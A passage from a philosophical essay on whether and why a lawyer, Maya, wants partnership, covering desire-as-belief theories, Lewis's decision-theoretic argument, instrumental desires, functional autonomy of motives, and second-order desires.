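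Gregory sees three advantages in the theory. It reconciles three claims that are plausible separately but seem to conflict: judgments about what one ought to do are beliefs, these judgments can move people to act, and only desires can move people to act. All three can be true if some beliefs are desires. The theory also explains why evidence changes what people want. Someone offered a friend's spare plane ticket to China decides whether he wants it by considering the sights, the food and the weather. Lastly, it explains why philosophers disagree about whether what people ought to do depends on their desires. If desires are beliefs about reasons, what it is rational for people to do depends on their desires, but what they really have reason to do does not, because those beliefs can be false.

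Beliefs and desires seem to have opposite directions of fit, and the theory has to account for this. Gregory answers that one state can have both directions if they concern different propositions. Maya's state would resemble the detective's record with respect to "I have a reason to pursue partnership", and the shopping list with respect to "I pursue partnership".

Gregory also gives an example in which, as in Maya's upbringing, a desire comes from what other people say. The trailer for *The King's Speech* made the film look very dull to him, but reviews and friends persuaded him that it was excellent, and he wanted to see it. Gregory takes this to count against Stampe and Oddie's view that desires are appearances of goodness, because the film still looked dull to him. The example is weaker evidence that his new belief *was* the desire, because he presumably already wanted to spend a good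 evening at the cinema and now believed that seeing this film was a way to do that. Similarly, if Maya's parents convinced her that partners are happy, an existing desire to be happy could account for her interest in becoming a partner.

### Lewis's argument from learning

In papers from 1988 and 1996, David Lewis tried to refute the view that desires are beliefs, in order to defend David Hume's view that beliefs do not rationally require any particular desires. His argument uses decision theory, the mathematical theory of how a rational person's beliefs and desires fit together. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) explains the argument in detail.

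Let A be the proposition that Maya becomes a partner, and G the proposition that A is good. P(G) is her confidence in G, from 0 to 1, and V(A) is how much she wants A, on a scale that also runs from 0 to 1. The desire-as-belief thesis is that, for any rational person, whatever her other beliefs,

V(A) = P(G).

If Maya is 50 per cent confident that partnership is good, she should want it to degree 0.5.

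Decision theory has its own rule for V(A). Suppose that partnership would bring either interesting cases or dull ones. Then V(A) is an average of the values of these two outcomes, and the weight of each is its probability *given that she becomes a partner*. Outcomes in which the firm turns her down have no weight. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, restate the argument in a form that runs roughly as follows:

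1. Before the firm's decision, V(A) = P(G).
2. Maya learns that A is true. A rational person who learns A adopts as her new confidence in G her old confidence in G given A, written P(G given A).
3. The thesis must still hold after she has learned this, so V(A) now equals P(G given A).
4. But learning A should not change V(A), because the weights in the average were already probabilities given A. Bradley and List call this the invariance requirement.
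5. So P(G) must have equalled P(G given A) all along.

The last line means that news of her promotion can't be evidence about whether partnership is good. That could be true of Maya on a particular day, but it is unlikely to stay true as she learns more. Suppose she starts with the probabilities in the first column below. A retiring partner, who knows both the firm's decision and what the job is like, then tells her only that she will become a partner or partnership is good, or both ("A or G"). This rules out the case in which she doesn't become a partner and partnership isn't good.

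| | Before | After learning "A or G" |
|---|---|---|
| She becomes a partner, and it is good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| She becomes a partner, and it is not good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| She does not become a partner, but it would be good | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| She does not become a partner, and it would not be good | 0.2 | 0 |
| P(G) | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| P(G given A) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At first P(G) and P(G given A) are both 0.5. Afterwards P(G) is 0.625 (0.25 + 0.375), while P(G given A) is still 0.5 (0.375 / 0.75). The thesis requires Maya to want partnership to degree 0.625, and steps 2 to 5 require P(G) and P(G given A) to be equal, so the thesis contradicts itself. This happens because P(G) includes cases where partnership would be good but she doesn't get it, and those cases have no bearing on how good it would be to get it.

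Lewis's 1988 version reaches the same result with evidence that makes a proposition more likely but not certain. *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995) adds the negative result described in its title. Claiming only that desire is roughly equal or proportional to belief doesn't help either, because, as Hájek and Pettit point out, learning can drive the two quantities far apart in either direction.

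### Which versions survive

Huw Price replied by replacing P(G) with P(G given A). On his version, how much Maya wants partnership depends on how confident she is that it is good, supposing she gets it. This seems right in ordinary cases too. If the firm is good at choosing people whom the work will suit, an offer would be evidence that partnership would be good for Maya, and she should take that into account in deciding how attractive it is. In the table, her desire would stay at 0.5. Price keeps the idea that a rational person's beliefs fix her desires, but Maya's desire no longer matches her confidence in any one proposition, so it is harder to say that the desire *is* a belief.

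Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek looked for ways to keep the original equation. One is to replace Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used, with a rival such as causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would cause rather than by what it is evidence for. This may not help much, since arguments like Lewis's also work in some forms of causal decision theory. Another way is to say that Lewis's result applies only to perfectly rational agents, which would save a version of the thesis for ordinary people like Maya.

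Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replaces the equation with expected goodness. Suppose Maya thinks becoming a partner would give her a 10 per cent chance of a wonderful life, worth 100 units of goodness, and a 90 per cent chance of one worth nothing. The expected goodness is 10, so she should want partnership more than a safe job worth 5, even though she thinks partnership will probably not be good. Broome shows that this version is consistent with decision theory. He also thinks followers of Hume and their opponents should both accept it, in which case it cannot settle whether desires are beliefs.

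Hájek and Pettit keep the equation but let the meaning of "good" depend on the person. If "partnership is good" means something like "I approve of partnership", then G is a different proposition for different people, and may become a different one for Maya when her attitudes change. Lewis's argument fails because it requires G to stay the same while her probabilities change. The drawback is that Maya and her mother no longer contradict each other when one calls partnership good and the other denies it, because each is reporting her own attitude. Hájek and Pettit answer that the two could still have something to argue about, provided they assume that people with the same information would approve of the same things.

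Bradley and List accept that the thesis conflicts with invariance in some cases, but deny that this is a problem. They separate facts about the world from facts about value and suppose that Maya treats the two as independent. If a rival resigns and her chance of promotion rises from 0.6 to 0.8, both P(G) and P(G given A) stay at 0.5, and the thesis still holds. The trouble in the table came from news that mixed the two kinds of fact. They argue that after such news, it is not surprising if her promotion would change her opinion of partnership, so there is little reason left to insist on step 4. But people often can't keep the two kinds of fact apart. Whether partnership is good presumably depends on the hours, and Maya could learn about those on any working day.

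*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) also criticises step 4, arguing that it conflicts with the standard formulation of Jeffrey's own theory. Decision theorists commonly assign a value of zero to whatever a person is already certain of. If Maya learned that she had become a partner, the value of A would drop to zero, much as people are supposed to stop desiring what they know they have. The paper also rejects, without using step 4, every version of the thesis that allows only two levels of goodness, so giving up invariance does not rescue the simplest versions. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, also argues that Lewis relied on an assumption that his own principles show to be false.

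Lewis's argument makes it hard to believe that the strength of a desire always equals confidence in a single, fixed proposition about goodness. It bears much less on whether Maya could think partnership good and not want it at all. Price's and Broome's versions survive the argument, and on both, a rational person with her beliefs would have some desire for partnership. Gregory's theory leaves open how strength of desire relates to strength of belief, and he postpones answering Lewis. Evidence more relevant to Maya's case comes from people who seem to have the belief without the desire.

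### Depression, listlessness and animals

A severely depressed man may stay in bed even though he believes that he has every reason to see his friends. He seems to have a belief about his reasons without a corresponding desire. Gregory replies that the man has the desire but that it fails to motivate him. He compares desires to beer, which can make people drunk but doesn't always do so. His main example is Sally, who knows that she has very good reasons to quit smoking but keeps smoking. If someone asked whether she would prefer to stop, it would be hard to believe her if she said no. Her problem is that she can't motivate herself to do what she wants.

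This is convincing about Sally, who is frustrated with herself, but less convincing about someone so listless that he wouldn't mind staying in bed for good. He might say that he doesn't want anything any more, and Gregory would have to treat that as a mistake or as a loose way of saying that nothing moves him.

Depressed people who make moral judgments but remain unmoved by them are not clear evidence for Humean externalism, the view that a moral judgment motivates people only with the help of a separate desire. Some externalists cite these cases, but Swartzer argues in *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression* that their argument needs an unstated general rule about what motivational states must be like. The obvious candidate is that a state which fails to motivate someone is not a motivational state. But depression also seems to stop ordinary desires from having their usual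 effects, so that rule would exclude many desires along with the judgments.

The Maya who merely praises partnership is a harder case for Gregory than the depressed man, because nothing is wrong with her and she pursues other things with energy. If a belief about reasons can motivate, it is odd that hers has not done so in years. Gregory allows that a lack of motivation can be evidence that someone has only a weak desire or none. He could therefore say that Maya believes she has only a slight reason to pursue partnership, and that she exaggerates when she praises it. He says something similar about Scanlon, who describes being unable to stop looking at computer advertisements although he judges that he has no reason to buy a new computer. Gregory thinks Scanlon overstates his desire and understates how much reason he thinks he has. That is plausible about the computer, but if a defender can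 always adjust the reported belief to match the desire, cases like Maya's could never count against the theory.

Gregory also has an answer to people who say they don't want to do something but think they should. In his example, Tabatha insists that she doesn't want to go to the dentist, then phones to say she wants an appointment. He thinks she isn't contradicting herself, because her first remark was only about the pain. On this reading, a lawyer who says she doesn't want to be a partner may mean that she doesn't want the hours. That will be true of some lawyers, but others would say the same about a partnership with short hours and pleasant colleagues. In their case, it is simpler to suppose that "want" means attraction.

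Animals raise the opposite difficulty, since they seem to have desires without beliefs about reasons. Gregory offers two replies. The first is that animals have simple versions of such beliefs. A cat can want milk without knowing that milk comes from mammals, so perhaps it can also take something to favour an action without knowing much about reasons. The second is that animals have only drives, which are less open to reasoning than desires are. He suggests that the first reply may fit chimpanzees and the second salmon.

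Gregory also uses drives to explain addiction. Someone may crave heroin while believing that she has very little reason to take it, and he suggests that a drive may be compelling her, perhaps together with a weak desire for the drug and a real desire to avoid withdrawal. He similarly separates feeling hungry from wanting to eat, since a person on a religious fast can feel hungry without wanting to eat. These distinctions are reasonable, but they reduce what the theory explains. If Maya stays at her desk because she craves praise, and no argument would change that, Gregory might have to call the craving a drive, while many people would say that praise is what she most wants.

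### Evidence from the brain

Timothy Schroeder, in another chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection, argues that neuroscience counts against Scanlon's view of action. Schroeder's target is cognitivism, the view that motivation has only one basic source, which is a belief, judgment, perception or similar state. He starts from the brain pathways that lead to bodily movement.

When someone finds a new book on her desk, seeing it and thinking about it ready several actions at once, such as reaching for it or saying "book". By default, the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures, suppress all of these actions. To release one, they combine signals from perception and thought with a dopamine signal from the reward system. Roughly, the dopamine signal reflects the difference between the reward the brain receives and the reward it expected. If a new book is a reward for her, this signal helps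 release the action of reaching for it. So action seems to depend on the reward signal as well as on perception and thought, and Schroeder considers three ways a cognitivist might explain the reward signal's role.

The cognitivist could say that ordinary intentional action doesn't need the reward system. Thoughts might produce movement without it in two ways. They might directly override the suppression of movement, but the best model of that is Tourette syndrome, in which people make movements and sounds they experience as involuntary. Or they might act through connections that past rewards have already built up in the basal ganglia, which is how habits work. In one experiment, people learned by trial and error which images predicted "rain" and which "shine". Patients who could not form new conscious memories improved almost as fast as healthy people. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which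 damages the dopamine signal, remembered the sessions normally but kept answering almost at random. Schroeder concludes that this second way is too much like habit to explain acting for a reason.

Parkinson's disease provides evidence against another proposal, that judgments about reasons are events in the reward system itself. As the disease gets worse, people find it harder to begin an action or to change from one to another, but what they say about their reasons stays the same. If the proposal were right, they would be losing the ability to judge what they should do. The reward system also lacks the connections to memory and consciousness that such judgments would need. Schroeder adds that activity in the reward system normally causes pleasure, while judging that one has a reason does not. That point is weaker, since Berridge's experiments suggest that raised dopamine makes animals want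 food more without making them enjoy it more.

The last option is that the reward system is one component of a judgment about reasons. Schroeder finds this more promising, but he objects that tastes and colours can also trigger the dopamine signal. If the taste of mango can move someone to take another slice without any judgment about reasons, there is more than one source of motivation. He proposes instead that an intrinsic desire is a representation of something, connected to the reward system in a way that makes that thing count as a reward.

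Schroeder presents these arguments as tentative. They seem strong against the idea that a judgment about reasons is enough to move someone. A cognitivist might reply that action also depends on the spinal cord, which nobody calls a desire. But the reward signal helps to determine *which* action a person takes, and that is much closer to what desires do. The arguments are less effective against Gregory, who does not claim that desires always motivate. He can say that Parkinson's patients still have their desires but that the disease stops those desires from leading to action.

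If Schroeder is right, Maya could believe for years that partnership is good without having the connection that would make it a reward for her, and so without intrinsically desiring it.

### Beliefs that cause desires

Michael Smith agrees with Hume that action requires a desire, and he does not think beliefs are desires. But he thinks a belief about reasons can cause a desire. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argues that to believe one has a reason to do something is, roughly, to believe that one would want to do it if one were fully rational. Someone who believes this and still doesn't want to do it is failing by her own standards. A rational person tends to resolve this conflict, and can do so by acquiring the desire.

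If Smith is right, Maya's parents could have given her a real desire for partnership by convincing her that she had reason to pursue it, because that belief would then have produced the desire. The desire should also respond to later changes in the belief, so if several partners persuade her that the life isn't worth it, she should begin to lose interest. But Smith does not predict that the belief will always produce the desire, because depression, weakness of will and other failures of rationality can prevent it. If Maya only praises partnership, he can say that she is irrational in this respect, or that she doesn't really believe what she says about her reasons. Unlike Gregory, he need not say that she already wants partnership.

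When a desire does follow the belief, an earlier desire may explain it instead. Perhaps Maya already wanted to be good, or rational, or to do whatever she should, and learned from her parents that this meant becoming a partner. *A Defence of a Humean View of Motivation* (1999) defends the general claim that an earlier desire is part of the original source of every motivation. The claim's Kantian opponents hold that moral motives and concern for one's own future can originate in beliefs alone. Lewis gave a similar explanation of someone who votes to hire the best candidate for a job, although he would much prefer another as a colleague. According to Lewis, the voter also had a "cold" desire, one without enthusiasm, to hire the best candidate, even though his belief about what would be good seems to have defeated his desires.

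Smith objects that this gives good people the wrong motives. He thinks a good person cares directly about things like honesty and her family's welfare, and that caring about them only because she ought to would be a kind of fetish. But this objection has little force in Maya's case. People suspect that she wants partnership only because she is supposed to want it, and saying that a better motive would look different does not defend her ambition.

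A better argument for Smith is that people seem able to reason without a desire to be rational. Someone who believes that the shop closes at six and that it is now seven will conclude that it is shut, whether or not she wants to be logical. If beliefs can produce further beliefs in this way, perhaps they can also produce desires. Humeans can answer that the comparison assumes what Smith has to prove, since they doubt that reasoning can produce a desire from beliefs alone.

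The two explanations differ on when Maya would lose interest in partnership. If her interest comes from a general desire to do what she should, it is a realizer desire, because becoming a partner would be an instance of doing what she should. It should fade if she stopped caring about doing what she should, even if she still thought she had good reasons to be a partner. On Smith's account, it should last as long as she believes she has those reasons and remains rational.

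Neither explanation works well if Maya's desires are selective. She probably believes that she should exercise more, learn a language and call her aunt. If she strongly wants to become a partner but has no desire to do any of these things, neither a general tendency to want what she believes she should nor a general desire to be good explains the difference. A desire for her parents' approval would easily explain it if partnership was the goal they praised.

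## Wanting something only as a means

If Maya wants partnership because it would win her parents' approval, her desire for it is instrumental. People who suspect this can still believe that she wants partnership, but they think this desire depends on her desire for approval and would not last long without it.

### How a means comes to attract someone

On the usual account, an instrumental desire comes from a desire for an end and a belief that something would help bring it about. Maya wants her parents to be proud of her, and she concludes, perhaps without noticing, that becoming a partner would make this more likely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rational person who reasons this way automatically comes to want the means. Other things being equal, she wants the means more if she wants the end more, or if it seems more useful.

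*Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief* (Cox 2020) defines instrumental desires as those that other desires and means-end beliefs rationally explain. A rational explanation makes sense of a desire as well as giving its cause. *On Giving Yourself a Sign* (Dealy 2024) compares two answers to the question of why someone wants to go to medical school. "I want to become a doctor" makes sense of the desire, while "I was brainwashed" gives only a cause. If Maya, asked the same question, answers "my parents always told me to", she may mean that she wants to please them, which would make her desire instrumental. Or she may only be describing how she acquired a desire that no longer has anything to do with pleasing them.

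Such explanations have to end somewhere. In a passage that Cox quotes, Hume imagines a man who exercises because he wants to stay healthy, and wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful. If someone asks why he hates pain, he has no further reason to give.

### Whether it is a separate state of mind

Maya desires approval and believes that partnership would bring it. Philosophers disagree about whether her desire for partnership is a third state of mind or just consists of her desire for approval and that belief.

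Thomas Nagel questioned how wanting an end and believing that something is a means to it could be enough to motivate someone to take that means. Thirst easily explains why someone drinks, but it less easily explains why she puts a coin in a drinks machine. Christine Korsgaard added that we can imagine a being who works out the means to its ends but feels no motivation to take them. Both concluded that people pursue means partly because they recognise a rational requirement to do so.

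Finlay (2023), in *Motivation to the Means*, replies that the desire for the end is enough to motivate someone to take the means. Many desires are for things that nobody can simply do, such as a father's desire that his children be happy. If that desire motivates him, it must motivate him towards bringing about their happiness. To believe that something is a means to an end is just to believe that it would help bring about the end. Anyone who wants an end is therefore already motivated towards what she takes to be the means. Nagel's case seems puzzling because "inserting coins" is an odd description of what the thirsty person is doing. If asked, she would probably say that she was getting a drink.

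Finlay accepts that people do not always take the means to what they want. The thirsty person may prefer to keep her coins because they are collector's items. He holds that wanting something consists in mental activity aimed at it, which can be as slight as looking for a way to get it or trying not to spoil one's chances. He imagines Jason, who desires his brother's wife but never acts on the desire. When Jason considers a job abroad, he briefly counts the separation from her as a reason against taking it, then recoils from the thought.

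Finlay believes that, strictly speaking, people desire things only for their own sake. If Maya cares about partnership only because of her parents, she wants their approval and pursues partnership without wanting it. Some people in her position would describe themselves this way. But Finlay's argument relies on the premise that motivation is essential to desire, which he defends against the pleasure-based theories and other rivals mainly by appealing to intuition. David Chan also thinks that philosophers don't need the idea of desires for means, since these have no motivational role of their own. He would say that Maya *intends* to become a partner.

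Michael Smith, in his half of Smith and Harcourt's *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality* (2004), treats instrumental rationality as a kind of coherence between what people want for its own sake and what they believe about means. He thinks an instrumental desire is just a non-instrumental desire and a means-end belief that are suitably related. If so, Maya does want partnership, much as someone who owns a matching left and right shoe owns a pair of shoes.

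Cox considers two arguments for Smith's view and rejects the first. It starts from the claim that a fully rational person who wants to be healthy, and believes that exercise is a means to health, *must* want to exercise. According to the argument, the best explanation of this is that her desire to exercise consists in her desire for health and her belief about exercise, together with her rationality. Cox replies that "fully rational" has two meanings. If it means that she conforms to every principle of rationality, then wanting to exercise is part of what makes her fully rational, so it can't also consist in her being so. In the same way, paying one's taxes is part of obeying the law and does not consist in obeying it. If "fully rational" means only that she is disposed to conform, the "must" is too strong, because a disposition could fail to show itself even when nothing obstructs it.

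The second argument, which Cox accepts, starts from the observation that people generally stop wanting a means as soon as they stop wanting the end or stop believing that the means will help achieve it. Smith's view explains this easily. If the desire for the means were a separate state caused by the other two, it might sometimes persist after they were gone, as a fire keeps burning after the match goes out. A defender of separate states can reply that some effects last only as long as their causes, as a lamp stays lit only while its switch is on. Cox agrees, but thinks that a few "stray" instrumental desires should still turn up, and says that nobody has observed any. He adds that a separate desire would be redundant, since the desire for the end and the belief already dispose the person to take the means.

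Alex Gregory thinks strays are common. In work he presented at the LSE, he defends a rational requirement to desire the means to one's ends, which would make little sense if such desires were not states in their own right. Suppose someone wants to visit a café next week because she believes its coffee is good. A friend convinces her that the coffee is awful, but she doesn't connect this with her plans and still says yes when asked whether she wants to go. Her desire has not become intrinsic, because she would drop it as soon as she noticed the mismatch. The same thing could happen with a café in a distant country that she never intended to visit, so what survives need not be an intention. Gregory also points out that a shopper can remember that she wants milk without remembering what she wanted it for.

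The café case describes an ordinary slip, and it makes Smith's view hard to accept without changes. Something similar could easily be true of Maya. She may have settled at fifteen on partnership as the way to make her parents proud, and seldom had a reason to reconsider. If they have since become proud of her whatever she does, she may still want partnership as a means to something she already has.

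### A simple model of the pull of a means

The idea that a means borrows its attraction from its ends can be put as a formula. For each end, let *s* be how strongly the person wants it, and let *r* be the rise in its probability if she gets the means. Then

pull of the means = (*s*₁ × *r*₁) + (*s*₂ × *r*₂) + ...

with one term for each end. Suppose Maya wants partnership for the sake of her parents' approval and for financial security. The numbers here are only illustrative, and nobody has measured anything of the kind.

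| End | Strength | Probability without partnership | Probability with partnership | Rise | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 10 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Security | 8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4 |

The pull of partnership is 6 + 4 = 10. Now suppose Maya learns that she has her parents' approval whatever she does. The probability of approval is then 1 with or without partnership, so the rise is 0 and the pull falls to 4. She wants approval as much as before, but partnership no longer helps her get it. The pull would also fall to 4 if she became certain that nothing would ever satisfy her parents.

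Some contributions can be negative. If Maya's desire for evenings with her friends has strength 5, and partnership would lower their probability by 0.4, the pull toward partnership falls by 2. An intrinsic desire for partnership also fits the formula, because partnership is then one of the ends, and getting it raises its probability from 0 to 1. If she wanted partnership for its own sake with strength 3, that would add 3 to the pull, and no discovery about her parents or her finances would remove it.

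The sum should include only what Maya wants for its own sake. If she wants money only for the security it brings, counting both would count security twice. And if someone wants money only to be happy, she has no reason to take a lucrative job that will make her miserable, but the job would score well if money counted as an end.

The model also assumes that the value of getting two ends is the sum of their separate values, although two flavours can be pleasant individually and unpleasant together. Nor does it define "without partnership". Partnership greatly improves Maya's chance of approval compared with unemployment, but may not improve it at all compared with becoming a judge.

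### Removing the end in thought

On this model, Maya can find out how much of her desire is instrumental by imagining that she is certain of her parents' approval, whatever she does, and asking herself how much partnership still attracts her. If the attraction disappears, she probably wanted partnership mostly for their approval. Dealy gives a reason to expect this to work. He notes that desires derived from other desires tend to vanish as soon as the connecting belief does. His example is a health enthusiast who stops believing that exercise is good for him and immediately stops wanting to exercise.

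Maya could easily misread the result if she has several ends. With the numbers above, a pull of 4 remains after she removes approval, and she might mistake this desire for security for an intrinsic desire. To rule this out, she would have to remove every end, including any she hasn't thought of. Ends can also substitute for each other. If her mother's praise or her colleagues' respect alone would make her feel successful, removing either one by itself may change very little, and she might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

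The test also fails to distinguish instrumental desires from realizer desires. If Maya wants partnership as an instance of professional success, it loses its appeal when she imagines no longer caring about success, just as it would if she wanted it as a means. Yet it would be odd to say that she wants partnership "only for the sake of" success, because that suggests she could have the success without the partnership.

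Dealy describes another kind of desire that the test can't distinguish from these. Tom has texted Judy to ask whether she likes him, and he badly wants her to reply "Yes". The reply would be a sign that Judy likes him, but it would not cause her to. Maya might similarly want partnership as a sign that she is as clever as her brother. If something else convinced her of this, she might lose interest in partnership, even though she never thought it would make her cleverer.

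Habits can mislead Maya in the opposite direction. She may go on staying at the office until nine after every reason for it has gone, because she always does. In an unpublished paper, *Liking versus Wanting*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers suggests how to recognise such a habit. He explains that familiar cues set off habitual actions directly, without any evaluation of the result. A habit can be hard to catch in time, but stopping it is seldom upsetting. A person with a goal tends to get frustrated when something blocks it, and looks for another way to reach it. So if the office closed early and Maya went home contentedly, her late nights were probably a habit, but if she took the files home with her, they probably served some goal.

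Finally, some ends are very hard to imagine away. Maya has wanted her parents' approval for as long as she can remember, and supposing that she is sure of it doesn't make her feel sure of it. Partnership may still attract her during the exercise because she half believes that she needs it to get their approval. A real change in her circumstances would be better evidence, for example if her parents became equally enthusiastic about her brother's bakery. Even then, she might need time to connect the news with her own plans, as the café case shows.

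### How a means can become an end

If Maya's interest in partnership survives all this, it may still have begun as an interest in approval. The psychologist Gordon Allport thought such changes were a normal part of growing up. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), he argues that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, much as a tree no longer depends on its seed. A sailor may go to sea to earn a living and still long for the sea when he is a rich banker. A good workman can't bring himself to do a sloppy job even when high standards cost him money. In the example closest to Maya's case, a student takes a subject because it pleases his parents and ends up absorbed in it, perhaps for life.

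He even thinks that people can come to have motives they once faked. A professional hostess who found her smiling role irksome may become fond of it and be unhappy without it. Maya could have said at fifteen that she wanted to be a partner, because that was the expected answer, and then come to want it through years of acting as if she did.

Allport supports these examples with experiments, but some of the results could be due to habit, without any new desire. Rats that had learned a long route to a goal kept using it for a time after learning a shorter one, and factory workers who had sped up for a bonus kept up the pace after the bonus ended. Experiments on interrupted tasks are more relevant. People who had to break off a trivial task tended to return to it, even against considerable opposition, which looks more like wanting to finish it.

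The psychologist William McDougall objected that if practice could turn a means into a motive, the most practised skills should be the most motivating. But people generally walk and get dressed for the sake of something else. Allport accepted the point and limited his claim to skills and interests that are still incomplete. A learner driver is eager to master driving, but once she can drive without thinking, she does it only to get somewhere. Art, science and love continue to motivate people because they always remain incomplete.

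With this limit, Allport's theory applies better to Maya's work than to her promotion. Legal problems never run out, so an interest in them could sustain itself for decades. But she can achieve partnership, and by Allport's reasoning the motive should subside when she does. If she has come to love the work itself, she might be just as happy doing it without the title.

Allport's examples have another possible explanation. Perhaps the banker remembers how happy he was at sea and wants to feel that way again. The sea would then still be a means, but to pleasure instead of money. Carruthers argues that people can form new intrinsic goals even when they expect nothing good from reaching them. He describes playing solitaire as a break from writing, deciding that this round will be the last, and then finding himself playing another. By now he is bored, doesn't expect to enjoy winning, and doesn't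 dread going back to work. Similarly, some drug addicts make elaborate plans to get a drug that they don't expect to like. Habit can't explain this, because an addict who usually injects the drug will be satisfied with snorting it.

Carruthers concludes that people acquire goals in two ways. They can imagine their options and choose the one that seems best, or the brain's reward systems can set a goal directly from earlier learning. He relies on experiments that separate wanting from liking. The solitaire example is weaker evidence, since a player might still expect a little relief when the cards come out. If Carruthers is right, years of praise could have made partnership Maya's goal without her ever finding it attractive. She would be upset if the firm turned her down, because people are upset when something frustrates their goals, but this would not mean that she had seen anything good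 in being a partner.

### Whether there is always a further motive

Once Maya's friends have explained her ambition as a wish for approval, they can ask what she wants approval for. The philosopher Adrian Piper thinks that the belief-desire model of motivation, on which people act to satisfy their desires, leads people to keep asking such questions forever. In the chapter *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*, she gives the example of Dick, who wants to become a better person and invites others to examine his faults. She argues that the model requires them to treat everything he says and does as a means to satisfying some further, unspoken desire. If Dick explains that his reasons are moral, they can ask what he hopes to gain by saying so. They may feel more manipulated as he confides in them more.

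Dick can't reassure himself either. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, which contains that chapter, Piper describes the regress from Dick's point of view. He may hold any belief about himself only because of some desire, and he may attribute that desire to himself only because doing so serves another desire, and so on. Maya might suspect that she wants partnership for the sake of approval, and then suspect that she accepts this explanation because it makes her look self-aware.

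One reply is that the model doesn't lead to this regress, because it implies that every action serves some desire, but not that every desire serves a further one. For Hume's man the chain ends with his hatred of pain, and for Dick it could end with his desire to be good. His confessions can be a means and still be sincere, since they may be a means to exactly what he says he wants. And if wanting to be better consists in activity that aims at becoming better, as on Finlay's account, then Dick's efforts can express that desire directly, without the gap that Piper sees between what he does and what he desires.

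Piper could answer that, even if the chain of motives has an end, nobody can be sure of having found it. That is true, but the mere possibility of a further motive is no reason to believe in one. She notes that in practice people accept the explanation that best fits their other beliefs about a person, and reconsider it if they learn something that doesn't fit. Often they need no deep motive, because absent-mindedness or naivety is enough. The belief-desire model is compatible with this practice, so her objection works better as a warning against habitual suspicion than as an argument against the model.

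A friend who thinks Maya wants partnership only for her parents' approval can say what would count against his view, such as her staying just as keen after they had made their approval unconditional. If he adds that she wants their approval only in order to feel safe, he needs new evidence. He might expect her to care less about their opinion once she felt safe for another reason, such as a happy marriage. If he can't think of any evidence that would count for or against this further motive, he has no good reason to add it.

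## Approving of a goal without being drawn to it

These explanations all assume that Maya wants partnership, at least as a means. But she might approve of partnership, take pride in aiming at it, and even wish that it excited her, yet feel very little about it and do very little to achieve it. Her attitudes would then go beyond believing that partnership is good, but they may not amount to wanting it.

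### Wanting to want

People can observe their own minds and approve or disapprove of what they feel, as Frankfurt (2005) notes in his Tanner Lectures. Maya may notice that she doesn't mind a colleague's promotion, and be annoyed with herself for it. If she wishes she did mind, she has a second-order desire, because she wants to want partnership.

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, distinguishes two kinds of second-order desire. One is just a desire to have another desire. A therapist who wants to feel his patients' craving for a drug has this kind, since he doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug. The other kind, a "second-order volition", is a desire to be moved to act by a particular desire. For example, a man may want to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. Frankfurt argues that this man must already want to concentrate, because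 he couldn't coherently want to be moved by a desire he didn't have.

If this is right, it matters how Maya words her wish. "I wish my ambition would win out over my laziness" implies that she has some ambition, but "I wish I were ambitious" doesn't. The argument seems too quick, though. Frankfurt mentions a possible exception, in which someone admires another person so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves that person, without knowing what it is. He need not already have that desire. Maya might admire a senior partner in this way. If she then learned that ambition drives the partner, she would want it to drive her too, but she might still have none.

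In a 1989 essay, David Lewis proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999), a reprint of that essay, defines values as the things people would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. So value depends on people's attitudes, but people can still be wrong about what is valuable.

On this theory, Maya could value partnership without wanting it. She would still have a motive to change herself, and might look for a mentor whose enthusiasm she could come to share. If she had no wish to become keener on partnership, her praise would express only an evaluative belief.

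The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theory requires the second-order desire to be intrinsic. The therapist, for example, wants to want the drug only as a means to understanding his patients, and nobody would say that he values the drug. The entry also suggests that second-order desires are typically instrumental, which raises the question of how often anyone values anything in Lewis's sense.

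Maya's wish to want partnership could easily be instrumental. A hypothetical choice between two pills could help test this. The first would make her truly ambitious, but nobody would notice. The second would leave her as she is but convince everyone, including her mother, that she was ambitious. If she prefers the second, she mainly wants ambition because of what others would think of her. Choosing the first wouldn't prove that her wish was intrinsic, since she might only want the long hours to feel less tedious.

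Perhaps Maya would still choose the first pill if the hours were going to be pleasant anyway, because she thinks partnership deserves to be wanted. This is the most favourable case for Lewis, but even here she seems to want the desire *because* she already values partnership. If so, her valuing it can't consist in wanting the desire. Lewis could reply that she didn't value partnership before she wanted the desire, and that "it deserves to be wanted" is just how she expresses her second-order desire. That may be true of some people, but Maya can give reasons for thinking partnership good that have nothing to do with her own desires.

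### Joe and Sheila

Joe is a student who is proud of his determination to succeed and spends most of the day at his desk. While there, he doodles, gazes outside, or moves his eyes down the page without taking anything in. He hasn't opened an article someone sent him about which subjects lead to the highest earnings. Sheila insists that she wants a job but makes little effort to find one. She owes money to many of her friends and borrows more each month to live on.

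Some writers on practical rationality describe such cases by dividing wants into urges and goals. An urge is an automatic emotional pull toward something, such as a hot drink on the table or a chance to avoid embarrassment. A goal, in their sense, is something a person tells herself she is aiming at when she thinks deliberately and in words. Joe has the goal of succeeding, but his urges are mostly to look out of the window.

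They compare this with a familiar division within belief. A man may say, and think, that he is good at chess but avoid any opponent strong enough to test him, which suggests that he expects to lose. One might conclude that people's urges likewise reveal what they really want, and that their goals are only things they say.

The lack of an urge to take the next step doesn't show that a person has no desire for the result. Hardly anyone feels an urge to take the car for an oil change. People do it because they have the goal of keeping the car in good condition, and they have that goal because they want the car to run. Someone who acted only on urges would skip the maintenance, and her car would soon break down even though she wanted to drive it.

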